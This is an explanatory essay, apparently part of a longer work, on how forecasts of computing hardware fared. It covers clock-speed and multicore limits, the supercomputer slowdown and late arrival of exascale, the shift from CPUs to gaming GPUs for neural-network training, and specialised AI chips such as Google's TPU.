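A National Research Council committee estimated that single-processor performance, which it measured mainly by clock speed, had grown about 100-fold per decade before 2004 and would grow only about twofold per decade afterwards. It called the difference between the two trends an "expectation gap" and put it at a factor of 10 in 2010 and 100 by 2020, although its growth rates imply about 500 by 2020.

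Its formal findings were that single processors would not return to their old rate of improvement in the foreseeable future, and that parallel computing was the only known alternative. But nobody had found a good general way to program parallel machines, and even if somebody did, power would limit the growth of parallel systems too within a decade.

The committee did identify one way to improve efficiency greatly. In a comparison of chips made with similar technology, those designed for a single application did about 1,000 times as much work per unit of energy as general-purpose processors. But designing such a chip typically cost $20 million to $50 million, and few markets were big enough to recoup that. The committee recommended research to make specialised designs cheaper. It did not foresee that one application might become valuable enough to justify the existing cost, as neural networks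 later did.

### The roadmap that Kurzweil used

The clock-speed projection that Kurzweil took from the 2002 industry roadmap failed because it was based on how fast transistors could switch, without accounting for whether a chip with hundreds of millions of them would overheat at that speed. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which chip companies used to coordinate their plans, derived its clock speeds in those years from the time a signal takes to pass through a chain of 12 inverters, which are among the simplest logic circuits.

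Kogge and Resnick compared successive editions with real machines. The projections matched the fastest processors in leading supercomputers reasonably well until 2004. The 2006 edition predicted 20 GHz by 2012, growth of almost 18% a year, although real processors had stopped near 3 GHz. Editions from 2007 to 2011 assumed about 8% a year, which was again too optimistic, and the 2012 edition assumed 4.3%. Kogge and Resnick considered the older curves roughly right about the transistors themselves, but real processors ran at about a tenth of the speed those transistors allowed, to avoid overheating.

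The mistaken clock-speed forecasts did little to undermine Kurzweil's predicted date for AI, which depended on calculations per dollar. But they show that an industry with excellent data on its own components could still misjudge the speed of its finished chips for several years in a row.

### The dark silicon study

Multicore chips seemed to offer a way round the power limit, at least for programs that can divide their work among many cores. *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2011) estimated how far adding cores would raise performance, and how much of each chip would be "dark", or switched off to prevent overheating.

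They combined three models:

- The device model projected the size, speed and power of transistors over five generations, from 45 to 8 nanometres. One version used the industry roadmap, which reached 8 nanometres in 2024. A more conservative version expected smaller gains in speed and reached the same size in 2018.
- The core model described the best available trade-offs between a core's speed, its area and its power. The researchers collected data on 152 real processors and fitted the trade-offs to 20 Intel and AMD chips from the 45-nanometre generation.
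- The multicore model estimated how fast a program would run on a chip with many such cores, taking account of memory delays and of how much of the program could run in parallel. It covered chips with a few powerful cores, like a CPU, and chips with many simple ones, like a GPU.

For each generation, the researchers added cores until the chip ran out of area or power, or stopped getting usefully faster. They limited the cores to 125 watts and 111 square millimetres, the same as the four cores of their baseline, an Intel Nehalem processor. Their test programs were the 12 benchmarks in PARSEC, a suite of parallel applications.

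With the roadmap's transistors, the best designs averaged a 7.9-fold speedup by 2024, compared with 32-fold if performance had doubled with each generation. The paper describes the shortfall as "nearly 24-fold", but that is the difference between the two figures, and their ratio is about four. With the conservative transistors, the average speedup was only 3.7-fold. More than half of the chip would be dark at 8 nanometres. GPU-like designs did worse than CPU-like ones, averaging 2.7-fold even on the roadmap's assumptions, so a forecaster reading the study had no obvious reason to expect GPUs to restore the trend.

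### Why the result did not limit neural-network training

The figure of 7.9 is an average, and the programs behind it differed enormously. The share of each program that could run in parallel ranged from 75% to 99.99%. This matters because of Amdahl's law:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / S)

Here f is the parallel share of the work and S is the speedup of that share. If f is 75%, even infinitely many cores can make the program only four times faster, because the remaining quarter still has to run in sequence. If f is 99.99%, the limit is 10,000 times faster. When Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues raised the power budget from 125 to 500 watts, eight of the 12 programs still sped up no more than tenfold, because the lack of parallel work limited them more than heat did.

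Training a neural network is closer to the other extreme, because most of the computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, and a chip can do many of those multiplications at once. The closest test in the study was ray tracing, a graphics calculation that follows many rays of light independently. The best chip for ray tracing had 4,864 cores at 8 nanometres, and only 8% of it was dark.

A simpler version of the model, which ignored memory delays, projected a speedup for highly parallel programs of up to 59-fold with the roadmap's transistors but only 11.3-fold with the conservative ones. The researchers considered the conservative projection closer to recent history. Even for highly parallel programs, an 11-fold gain per chip over a decade would be far too little to explain the growth in training compute.

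The other limits came from what the researchers held constant. They assumed a fixed area and a fixed amount of power for each chip, while GPU makers were already letting power rise. They modelled general-purpose cores and acknowledged that their model left out specialised computing units, which is where AI accelerators later made large gains. Most importantly, they studied a single chip. A limit on the speed of one chip does not determine how many chips a developer will buy, and a training run that divides its work well can use thousands. These choices were reasonable for a study of the future of ordinary processors, but the resulting 7.9-fold figure does not measure how much computation an AI project could afford.

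### What AI forecasters knew in 2013

At least one prominent forecaster had followed this debate closely. In October 2013 Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon*, an interview with the study's lead author. Muehlhauser asked how likely a breakthrough was and how the industry might keep computations per dollar growing at their historical rate.

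Esmaeilzadeh said that the price of one MIPS had fallen from roughly $5,000 in 1971 to about four cents, and that this decline was in danger of slowing sharply. Some people in industry and academia had found the 2011 paper too pessimistic, but he thought it might be too optimistic, because device physicists had told him the problem was dire and his group's preliminary measurements were worse than its projections. He also worried that if companies could not use the extra transistors, they might stop paying for the factories needed to make them, and Moore's law would end before it reached any physical limit.

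He had two main hopes, specialisation and approximate computing. Chips designed for a single application were orders of magnitude more efficient than general-purpose ones, and GPUs were a programmable compromise between the two. Approximate computing saves energy by tolerating small errors in tasks such as image processing or web search, which have no single correct answer. His group had designed "neural processing units" that replaced a frequently used piece of an ordinary program with a neural network that imitated it.

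In retrospect, this is a good list, because neural networks tolerate imprecise arithmetic and developers went on to train them on specialised chips. But Esmaeilzadeh was looking for ways to keep general-purpose computing improving as it had before, and neither he nor Muehlhauser discussed what would happen if chips were specialised for AI. The interview is therefore decent evidence that forecasters' caution about hardware did not come from ignorance of chip engineering. They knew the general trend was faltering, and had less reason to ask whether the trend for one kind of arithmetic would be different.

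### Memory and supercomputers

Memory was also improving more slowly, in both capacity per chip and capacity per dollar. For 20 years, the capacity of new chips of DRAM, a computer's main working memory, had quadrupled every three years. Muehlhauser and Rieber reported that it doubled only every two years after 1998, and just once between 2006 and 2010. Hard drive prices had fallen exponentially for about 30 years, but they rose for a while after floods in Thailand damaged factories in October 2011.

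Kogge and Resnick attributed part of the DRAM slowdown to manufacturers making the chips smaller to save money. They were also concerned about the connections between memory and processor, because the number of contacts on a chip and the speed of each wire were growing much more slowly than the chip's capacity for arithmetic. They estimated that the ratio of a processor's data transfer rate to its computing rate had fallen almost 100-fold from its peak. A forecast based only on FLOP/s could therefore overstate what a machine would achieve.

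Supercomputers give the clearest record of a slowdown, because the TOP500 list has appeared twice a year since 1993. It ranks machines using Linpack, a program that solves a large system of linear equations. Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015) found in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* that performance had grown by a factor of 1.91 a year until 2008. After that, the performance of the slowest machine on the list grew by a factor of only 1.55 a year, and the average of all 500 slowed similarly from 2013. Over 11 years, the earlier rate multiplies performance by about 1,000 and the later rate by about 100. In June 2014, nine of the top ten machines were unchanged, and The Register (2014) quoted the list's compilers as saying that overall growth was "at a historical low".

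Strohmaier and colleagues found that, in machines without GPUs or other special processors, the performance of each processor chip grew by a steady factor of 1.45 a year. The number of processors in a new machine grew by a factor of 1.29 a year before 2008 and only 1.07 afterwards. Multiplying the rates gives total growth of 1.87 a year for the earlier period and 1.55 for the later one, so slower growth in the size of machines accounts for nearly all of the slowdown. In 2019, however, Erich Strohmaier attributed the persistent slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, according to The Next Platform (2019). The two explanations may overlap, because chips that use more power make a large machine more expensive to run.

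Sandberg and Bostrom's supercomputer trend, equivalent to growth by a factor of 1.86 a year, came from the same list, so much of it reflected larger machines rather than cheaper computing. The trend also stopped holding in 2008, the year they published. At a factor of 1.55 a year, a tenfold improvement takes more than five years.

### The exascale machine that came late

Supercomputer engineers had their own public forecast of when an exascale machine would arrive. Such a machine performs 10^18 FLOP/s, a thousand times as many as the first petascale machines. Roadrunner reached petascale in 2008, 11 years after the first machine passed 10^12 FLOP/s, so at the same pace exascale would have come in 2019.

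DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted exascale computing sooner. In 2007 it asked the computer scientist Peter Kogge to lead a study of whether exascale was feasible by 2015, as he recalled in IEEE Spectrum (2011). The conditions were 20 megawatts of power and 500 racks of equipment (Kogge, 2009). In September 2008 the group concluded that current trends were "insufficient" to reach exascale in the next five to ten years. *Power a Major Hurdle on Road to Exascale*, in Scientific Computing, reported that this conclusion shocked the field.

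The target date then slipped. *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges* assumed an exascale machine would be delivered in 2018, for less than $200 million and within the same 20 megawatts. By 2014, when Villa, Johnson and colleagues described Nvidia's research on the problem, the goal was 2020. In 2013, Horst Simon, deputy director of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and an editor of the TOP500, bet $2,000 that nobody would reach exascale by 2020, as reported in insideHPC's *Wagering Against Exascale* (2013).

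Power was the main reason for the doubts. Titan, the fastest supercomputer at the start of 2013, used a little over 8 megawatts to deliver almost 18 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The Register (2013) estimated that an exascale machine built the same way would need 144 megawatts, but it multiplied Titan's power by 18 instead of about 56, the required increase in speed. The correct figure is around 450 megawatts, more than 20 times the target. ASCAC (2014), an advisory committee to the US Department of Energy, concluded that an evolutionary approach, based on small improvements, "will not be adequate" to close the gap.

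Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the first machine on the TOP500 list to pass 10^18 FLOP/s. TOP500's *ORNL's Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (2022) gives its speed as 1.102 × 10^18 FLOP/s and its efficiency as about 52 billion FLOP/s per watt, which implies a power draw of about 21 megawatts. That was very close to the DARPA study's power target, but Frontier arrived seven years after the study's date. It was also four years behind the 2018 goal and two years behind the 2020 goal. Sandberg and Bostrom's optimistic column, which gave 2019 for the same speed, was three years early.

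There is some doubt about which machine reached exascale first. China reportedly already had two exascale systems, one of which had been running for more than a year, but had not submitted either to the TOP500 list (insideHPC, *Frontier Named No. 1 Supercomputer on TOP500 List*, 2022). Japan's Fugaku had a theoretical peak above 10^18 FLOP/s but reached less than half of that on Linpack. Even if the Chinese machines count, the 2015 and 2018 dates were too early.

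In the one case where hardware engineers set themselves a dated target for raw speed, the hardware came late, as the pessimists among them had expected. However, the target was for the 64-bit arithmetic required by Linpack, which neural networks don't need. On a related benchmark that allows shorter numbers for much of the work, TOP500 lists Frontier at 6.86 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and Fugaku had already reached about 2 × 10^18.

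## How graphics processors became the hardware for neural networks

While engineers worried about clock speeds, shops were already selling graphics processors (GPUs), which got their speed by doing many calculations at once. Manufacturers had designed GPUs for video games, but they also suited neural networks, because training a network consists mostly of matrix multiplication, which splits into a huge number of small, independent calculations.

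### Training as matrix multiplication

A unit in a neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, which is the strength of that connection, and adds up the results. Multiplying two matrices, which are tables of numbers, repeats this multiply-and-add for each row of the first and each column of the second. A single matrix multiplication can therefore compute these sums for every unit in a layer and every example in a batch.

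Suppose a layer has two units with three inputs each, and the batch contains two examples. The numbers in brackets are the weights of each unit and the inputs from each example:

| | Example A (2, 1, 4) | Example B (1, 0, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 (1, 2, 1) | 1×2 + 2×1 + 1×4 = 8 | 1×1 + 2×0 + 1×3 = 4 |
| Unit 2 (3, 1, 2) | 3×2 + 1×1 + 2×4 = 15 | 3×1 + 1×0 + 2×3 = 9 |

No cell depends on any other, so four processors could fill in all four at the same time. Twelve processors could do all the multiplications at once, though they would then have to combine their products.

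A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, working on 100 examples, has 100,000 such cells and needs 100 million multiplications. It repeatedly uses the same 1.2 million weights, inputs and outputs, so a chip that keeps them near its arithmetic units can do well over 100 operations for each number it fetches or stores. This reuse helps with the problem that worried Kogge and Resnick, the growing gap between a processor's arithmetic speed and the speed at which data reaches it.

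Training requires two more multiplications of about the same size for each layer. Backpropagation multiplies the errors in a layer's output by the weights to find how much the previous layer contributed to them. It then multiplies the errors by the layer's inputs to find how to adjust each weight. Training on an example therefore takes about three times as much computation as running the network on it.

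Some of the work has to happen in order, because each layer needs the output of the one before it and each round of adjustments usually starts from the result of the last. But a network with ten layers has only a few dozen such steps per batch. Each step can contain millions of independent operations, so the parallel share of the work, as defined in Amdahl's law, is very close to 100%.

### Throughput instead of clock speed

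Work like this depends on throughput, the number of operations that the whole chip completes per second, much more than on the time that one operation takes. The Nvidia GPUs that GfxSpeak's *2007* described had 128 cores running at 1.35 GHz, less than half the clock speed of a fast CPU. If each core multiplies one pair of numbers per cycle, the chip does about 170 billion multiplications a second. A dual-core CPU at 3 GHz, with each core multiplying four pairs per cycle, does 24 billion.

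*Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) described how a GPU devotes more of its transistors to arithmetic than a CPU does, and fewer to the caches and control circuits that help a CPU run unpredictable programs. Programs that branch often or access memory irregularly therefore run badly on a GPU.

### From game graphics to CUDA

GPUs were developed to calculate the colour of every pixel in a game. Ian Buck, later a vice president at Nvidia, recalled in an interview quoted by Nvidia that early game programs had only four to eight instructions but ran on a million pixels, 60 times a second. His research group at Stanford noticed that matrix multiplication fitted the same pattern. The group developed Brook, a programming language for using GPUs on problems other than graphics, and Buck took the work to Nvidia in 2004, according to The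 Next Platform.

In 2005, researchers had to express their calculations as drawing operations to run them on a graphics card. *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, by Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, explained that year how to do this for a small neural network. They stored the network's numbers as pixel colours, then had the card draw a rectangle whose pixels held the answers. Even adding up a row of numbers took several rounds of drawing, because the program for one pixel could not read the results for its neighbours.

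Nvidia removed most of this difficulty with CUDA, which let people program its GPUs in a language similar to C. The company introduced it in November 2006 and released the first version in 2007. *Scalable Parallel Programming with CUDA* (Nickolls, 2008), a tutorial, gave the same diagnosis as the National Research Council later would. Individual cores were no longer getting faster, but the number of processors on a chip was doubling every 18 to 24 months, so programmers needed software that could use however many processors a chip had. CUDA solved that problem only for programs with enough independent calculations.

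By CUDA's fifth anniversary, Nvidia had sold more than 350 million GPUs that could run it, and over 500 universities were teaching it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's CUDA is Already 5 Years Old*. Video games were a large enough market to pay for specialised chips, though the National Research Council committee had doubted that there were many such markets. AI researchers could buy the GPUs developed for games for a few hundred dollars.

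### The first networks trained on GPUs

The early gains from GPUs were small. Steinkraus and colleagues trained a network 3.3 times faster on an Nvidia card than with basic code on a 3 GHz Pentium 4, but Intel's library of optimised routines made the Pentium 2.2 times faster, so the GPU's advantage over optimised code was only about 1.5-fold. The Pentium was faster when the network had 200 units instead of 1,000. A rival card from ATI was faster than the Nvidia card, but it stored numbers in 24 bits instead of 32, and the networks trained on it made about twice as many errors.

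The following year, in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006) did something similar for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. They rearranged the image data so that each layer became one matrix multiplication. With an optimised library, the CPU version then ran 2.4 to 3 times faster than the original, and a GPU version ran 3.1 to 4.1 times faster.

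The reported gains became much larger with CUDA and newer cards. Raina and colleagues used a GTX 280, a gaming card with 240 cores, to train networks 12 to 72 times faster than a dual-core CPU. Training their largest network, which had 45 million weights, on a million examples took 29 minutes instead of more than a day. *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors* (Scherer and Behnke, 2009) reported a roughly 100-fold gain.

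Getting such results took careful programming. Raina and colleagues found that moving data between a computer's main memory and the card could take far longer than the arithmetic. In one example, multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices took 20 milliseconds, and they attributed only 0.5% of that time to computation. The percentage can't be right, because it implies 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, about 20 times the card's peak, but slow transfers were a real problem. To reduce them, they kept all the weights on the card throughout training and sent the examples in large batches.

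Researchers used the extra speed to train bigger networks for longer, which mattered more for forecasting than the speed itself. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) did this in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* using plain backpropagation, which many people thought worked poorly for networks with many layers. Their best network had 12 million weights and misread 0.35% of the digits in a standard test, compared with 0.39% for the best earlier method, which was more complicated. Training took 114.5 hours on a GTX 280, a GPU that ran the main routines 40 times faster than a CPU, so the same run on a CPU would have taken about six months. They concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

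### Google's 16,000 CPU cores

Google tried to get more computation by using more ordinary computers. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion connections for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores in total. Other large networks of the time had around 10 million connections.

The training data were 10 million unlabeled frames from YouTube videos. The network learned to compress and reconstruct each image, and the researchers checked whether any single unit responded to faces. The best one distinguished faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". When they removed the images with detectable faces from the training data, accuracy fell to 72.5%. Other units responded to human bodies and to cats, which made the experiment famous.

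The researchers then trained the network further on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It correctly classified 15.8% of test images into about 22,000 categories, compared with the previous best of 9.3%. A copy trained without the YouTube data reached 13.6%, so most of the improvement came from using a big network and a lot of labelled data.

Google needed special software, called DistBelief, to train a network across so many machines. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) described how it could train one network on tens of thousands of CPU cores. The YouTube experiment used five copies of the network, each running on 169 machines. The copies worked on different parts of the data and sent their adjustments to a shared set of servers without waiting for each other. Communication between machines added a lot of overhead, and a small number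 of faster chips would have needed much less of it.

### AlexNet's two gaming cards

Later in 2012, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described the network now called AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Researchers usually measure the growth of training compute from this network. AlexNet had 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million labelled ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, gaming cards that cost roughly $500 to $600 each.

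Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so the researchers put half the units on each card, and the halves exchanged data only at certain layers. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, their entry failed to include the right label among its five guesses for 15.3% of the images, while the runner-up failed for 26.2%. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, but a single network, with an error rate of about 18%, would still have won easily.

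The Google experiment and AlexNet are hard to compare because they used different tasks and different kinds of network. AlexNet had far fewer weights than Google's network, partly because a convolutional network reuses each weight across the image. AlexNet showed that two graphics cards in one computer were enough for a major advance. The AlexNet paper also stated that its results should improve with faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

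### Google's experiment on three machines

In 2013 a group that included Andrew Ng, who had also worked on Google's experiment, repeated it with GPUs. Their paper, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013), describes a cluster of 16 servers, each with four GTX 680 gaming cards. ("COTS" means "commodity off-the-shelf".) Three of the servers, with 12 GPUs, could train a network with a billion weights in a couple of days, and all 16 could train one with 11 billion weights in about three days.

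Their first attempt ran at only 3 × 10^11 FLOP/s per card. Google's design connected each unit to its own small patch of the image, which left the weight matrix mostly empty, and GPUs handle such matrices poorly. The researchers therefore grouped the units into blocks, with every unit in a block connected to the same patch, which turned the work into many smaller multiplications of full matrices. The three main operations then ran at 7 to 9 × 10^11 FLOP/s, between a fifth and a third of the card's theoretical peak.

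They also had to connect the servers. A GPU could process a training image in milliseconds, but sending a gigabyte of weights over ordinary Ethernet would have taken at least eight seconds. The group therefore used InfiniBand, a much faster type of network common in supercomputers. Even then, adding GPUs did little to speed up small neural networks, which didn't have enough computation to divide among them.

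The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear* (2013), citing Wired, put the cost of Google's equipment at about $1 million and that of the GPU system at $20,000. The lower figure must refer to the version with three servers, because 64 cards at their launch price of $499 would have cost about $32,000 alone. The GPU system was still about 50 times cheaper for a network of similar size.

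The fiftyfold drop in the experiment's cost came from better utilisation and software as well as cheaper arithmetic. If each of Google's cores had a peak of about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, which was typical of server chips, the cluster's total peak was around 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Twelve GTX 680s had a combined peak of under 4 × 10^13. Google's cluster had several times more theoretical speed, but apparently spent much of its time on work other than arithmetic. The factor of 50 is also only rough, because the two groups' training procedures were not identical.

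### A CPU and a GPU from 2013

Manufacturers' specifications allow a cleaner comparison. The table shows the peak speed for 32-bit arithmetic and the approximate launch price of a high-end desktop CPU, a server CPU and a gaming GPU, all released in 2013.

| | Intel Core i7-4770K | Intel Xeon E5-2690 v2 | Nvidia GTX 780 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | 4.5 × 10^11 FLOP/s | 4.8 × 10^11 FLOP/s | 4.0 × 10^12 FLOP/s |
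| Price | $339 | $2,057 | $649 |
| Rated power | 84 watts | 130 watts | 250 watts |
| Speed per dollar | 1.3 × 10^9 | 2.3 × 10^8 | 6.1 × 10^9 |
| Speed per watt | 5.3 × 10^9 | 3.7 × 10^9 | 1.6 × 10^10 |

The GPU was about nine times as fast as the desktop CPU but cost nearly twice as much, so it delivered almost five times the speed per dollar. Its speed per dollar was 26 times that of the server CPU, mainly because Intel charged so much more for server chips. Both gaps narrow when the price of the computer that a GPU needs is included.

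These ratios are much smaller than some of the speedups researchers had reported, partly because CPUs had since improved by handling more numbers in each cycle. In Raina and colleagues' comparison, the GTX 280 had a peak speed of just over 9 × 10^11 FLOP/s, about 18 times the dual-core CPU's peak of about 5 × 10^10. The measured speedup was 72-fold, so the CPU code must have used less of its chip's capacity than the GPU code did.

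The GTX 780 was slower than the desktop CPU at 64-bit arithmetic because Nvidia limited it to one twenty-fourth of its 32-bit speed. Anyone who judged the card by its 64-bit speed, the measure used in scientific computing and for the TOP500 list, would have thought it a poor purchase.

### A one-time gain

Switching from CPUs to GPUs gave developers more computation per dollar, but they could make that switch only once. After that, further gains in computation per dollar depended on how fast GPUs improved.

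A one-time gain in computing power per dollar shifts a forecast by a fixed number of years, as does an error in the estimate of the brain's computing power. If prices fall tenfold every four years, a fivefold gain brings the date forward by just under three years, and a 50-fold gain by about seven. Grace's price of 10^-13 dollars an hour for one FLOP/s implies that $1 million of hardware lasting three years would provide about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 2015. In 2013, $1 million would have bought about 1,500 GTX 780s, with a combined peak of 6 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Even if half of the money went on servers and networking, the cards' combined peak would have been about eight times what Grace's price implied. At Grace's rate of improvement, prices would take less than four years to fall that far.

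The yearly improvement is harder to measure over such a short period. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) found in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* that their program ran two to three times faster on a GTX 480 than on its predecessor, the GTX 285. They attributed much of the gain to a new cache, so the newer card probably used a larger share of its peak speed as well as having a higher peak. Performance per dollar at launch prices improved more slowly. The GTX 580 of late 2010 offered about 3.2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per dollar, the GTX 680 of March 2012 offered 6.2 × 10^9, and the GTX 780 of May 2013 offered slightly less than the GTX 680. Performance per dollar therefore roughly doubled in two and a half years. That rate would give a tenfold gain in eight to nine years, close to the slow rate that AI Impacts found in 2017.

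The switch from CPUs to GPUs was gradual. Epoch AI found that training compute began to grow much faster between 2010 and 2012, but without a visible jump. AlexNet already ran on GPUs, so none of the growth after it can come from abandoning CPUs. Even a 50-fold gain from the switch is less than two orders of magnitude, whereas the trend Epoch AI fitted to training compute rises by about eight orders of magnitude from 2010 to 2022.

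### What a forecaster could have known in 2013

All of these results were public by June 2013, in papers that were free to read and whose significance was easy to see. *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a post on the blog Educating Silicon written the week Google's researchers presented their experiment, observed that they had beaten the previous best results "just by throwing more computation at the problem". Sandberg and Bostrom had noted the low price of GPU arithmetic five years earlier. A forecaster could have corrected the hardware price in an afternoon by basing it on what neural-network researchers were actually buying.

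Few people had much reason to take account of the shift to graphics processors. The standard price series followed CPUs and so didn't show it. Only a small number of groups trained large networks, and Coates and colleagues thought Google's resources were beyond the reach of most researchers in the field. Past attempts to use unusual chips were also discouraging. Steinkraus and colleagues, one of whom had seen or taken part in several, wrote that dedicated hardware for machine learning "typically ends up in disaster" because it is expensive, has poor software and soon becomes obsolete.

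The evidence that making networks bigger would keep improving them was also mixed. When Coates and colleagues increased their network from 1.8 billion to 11 billion weights, the accuracy of its best face-detecting unit fell from 88.2% to 86.5%, and the units for bodies and cats got worse too. They had more computing power than they knew how to use. AlexNet suggested that bigger networks did perform better, but it was a single result, and a cautious reader could have concluded that it applied only to image recognition.

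The most useful clue for forecasters was the low cost of the hardware. AlexNet was the work of three university researchers, and its two graphics cards cost about $1,000, the sum Moravec had allowed for an entire human-level machine. Google had already used $1 million of equipment, the limit Grace would propose two years later for a finished human-level AI, on an experiment best known for producing a unit that recognised cats. Even if the price of computing stopped falling, spending could grow a thousandfold from AlexNet's level before it reached $1 million.

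## How specialised chips changed the price of computation

Even the gaming cards of 2013 were a compromise for neural networks, because Nvidia had designed them to render graphics. Companies then began to design chips, or parts of chips, for the arithmetic of neural networks. Compared with a general-purpose processor, these AI accelerators have less control logic, faster memory and faster links to other chips. They also have large units for multiplying matrices and use numbers with fewer bits.

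The first three changes raise the FLOP/s per dollar term in the identity for training compute, because they fit more arithmetic onto the same silicon. Fast memory and links raise utilisation, though they add to a chip's price without adding arithmetic. The links also make it worthwhile to spend money on thousands of chips for one training run.

### Google's voice-search problem

Google's engineers had discussed specialised chips since 2006 but decided against them, because the few applications that could use them could run almost for free on spare capacity in the company's data centres. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) explains that a projection made in 2013 changed this. If people used voice search for three minutes a day, and Google recognised their speech with neural networks, its data centres would have to double in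 size, which would have been very expensive with CPUs.

Google set out to build a chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), with ten times the cost-performance of a GPU, and had it running in its data centres 15 months later. The first version only ran networks that were already trained, a task known as inference, and Google bought ordinary GPUs for training.

The National Research Council committee put the cost of designing a specialised chip at $20 million to $50 million, a small sum next to the cost of doubling Google's data centres. Forecasters in 2013 could not have known about the projected doubling, though, because Google published a detailed account of its chip only in 2017.

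### How the first TPU worked

The chip is built around a grid of 256 × 256 multipliers, 65,536 in all. In each cycle, each one can multiply two 8-bit numbers and add the product to a running total. At 700 million cycles a second, this gives a peak of 65,536 × 2 × 7 × 10^8, or about 9.2 × 10^13 operations a second. The GPU that Google compared it with, one of the two chips on an Nvidia K80 card, had a peak of 2.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

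Reading a number from a large on-chip memory takes much more energy than multiplying it. The TPU therefore holds the weights in place and passes each input from one multiplier to the next across the grid, so it reads each input once and uses it 256 times.

Control circuits take up 2% of the chip. The chip has no caches and none of the hardware a CPU uses to predict what a program will do next. The server sends it about a dozen kinds of instructions, and a single instruction can take thousands of cycles to run.

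According to figures that Jouppi and colleagues cite, multiplying 8-bit whole numbers can take a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the chip area of multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers. For addition, the 8-bit numbers take a thirteenth of the energy and a thirty-eighth of the area.

Google tested the TPU on six of its own applications, which represented 95% of its inference work. Weighted by how much Google used each one, the TPU was 29 times as fast as an Intel server CPU of the same period and 15 times as fast as the K80 GPU. The results varied widely, and on one application the TPU only matched the K80. Google would not publish what it paid for chips, so the researchers used performance per watt as a stand-in for performance per dollar. A server with TPUs did 17 to 34 times as much work per watt as a server with CPUs alone, and 14 to 16 times as much as one with K80s.

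These results don't carry over to training. One of Google's applications had to respond to users within seven milliseconds. A GPU works best on large batches, which take longer to process, so the limit held the K80 to 37% of its maximum throughput on that application. Training has no such limit, so the batches can be as large as the memory allows. Google had also slowed the K80 by switching off its faster clock setting to avoid overheating its servers.

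### Tensor cores and shorter numbers

Nvidia added matrix units, which it called tensor cores, to its own chips in 2017, starting with the V100. An ordinary GPU core multiplies one pair of numbers at a time, while a tensor core multiplies two small matrices in one operation, so the chip uses less of its energy to fetch instructions and move data.

On the V100, switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers roughly doubled the peak speed, and using the new tensor cores multiplied it by about four again. According to Epoch AI, the chip's ordinary cores reach 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers and 3.1 × 10^13 with 16-bit numbers, while its tensor cores reach 1.2 × 10^14 with 16-bit numbers.

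Networks can learn with 16-bit numbers because training tolerates small rounding errors. A 32-bit floating-point number uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the digits. Google's 16-bit format, bfloat16, keeps the eight exponent bits but has only seven for the digits. It covers nearly the same range as the 32-bit format, but it stores π as 3.140625. Rounding errors of that size partly cancel out over many examples, and chips reduce the error further by adding up the products in 32 bits.

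Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) compared arithmetic speeds on chips that developers commonly used for machine learning. Matrix units working with 16-bit numbers were about eight times as fast as the same chip's ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and 15 times as fast on Nvidia's H100. Peak 32-bit speed doubled every 2.3 years, so an eightfold gain equalled about seven years of progress at that rate.

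Most of this gain can happen only once, as with the change from CPUs to GPUs. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, reports that common number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to go further.

### Memory, links and utilisation

Faster arithmetic helps only if data arrives in time. The first TPU could read 34 billion bytes of weights a second from its main memory, and to keep all its multipliers busy it had to use each byte about 1,350 times. One of Google's six applications used each byte only 64 times. Each use is a multiplication and an addition, so on that application the memory limited the chip to about 4.4 × 10^12 operations a second (34 × 10^9 × 64 × 2). Jouppi and colleagues measured 3.7 × 10^12, which is 4% of the peak. On average, the six applications used 23% of the multipliers' capacity. The researchers calculated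 that the K80's type of memory would have roughly tripled the TPU's speed without any change to its arithmetic.

The gap between computing speed and memory that worried Kogge and Resnick has kept growing. Epoch AI found that memory capacity and bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read its memory) doubled only about every four years. With the settings Google used, a K80 chip could do about 18 floating-point operations for each byte it read. An H100 can do about 300 with 16-bit numbers, so a program has to reuse each byte about 17 times as often to keep the chip fully busy. Training a large network allows that much reuse because its matrices are so big.

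Designers have narrowed the gap between processor speed and memory bandwidth with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor. It is now the most expensive component of an AI chip. This memory makes a chip look like worse value in peak FLOP/s per dollar, but without it much of the peak speed would go unused.

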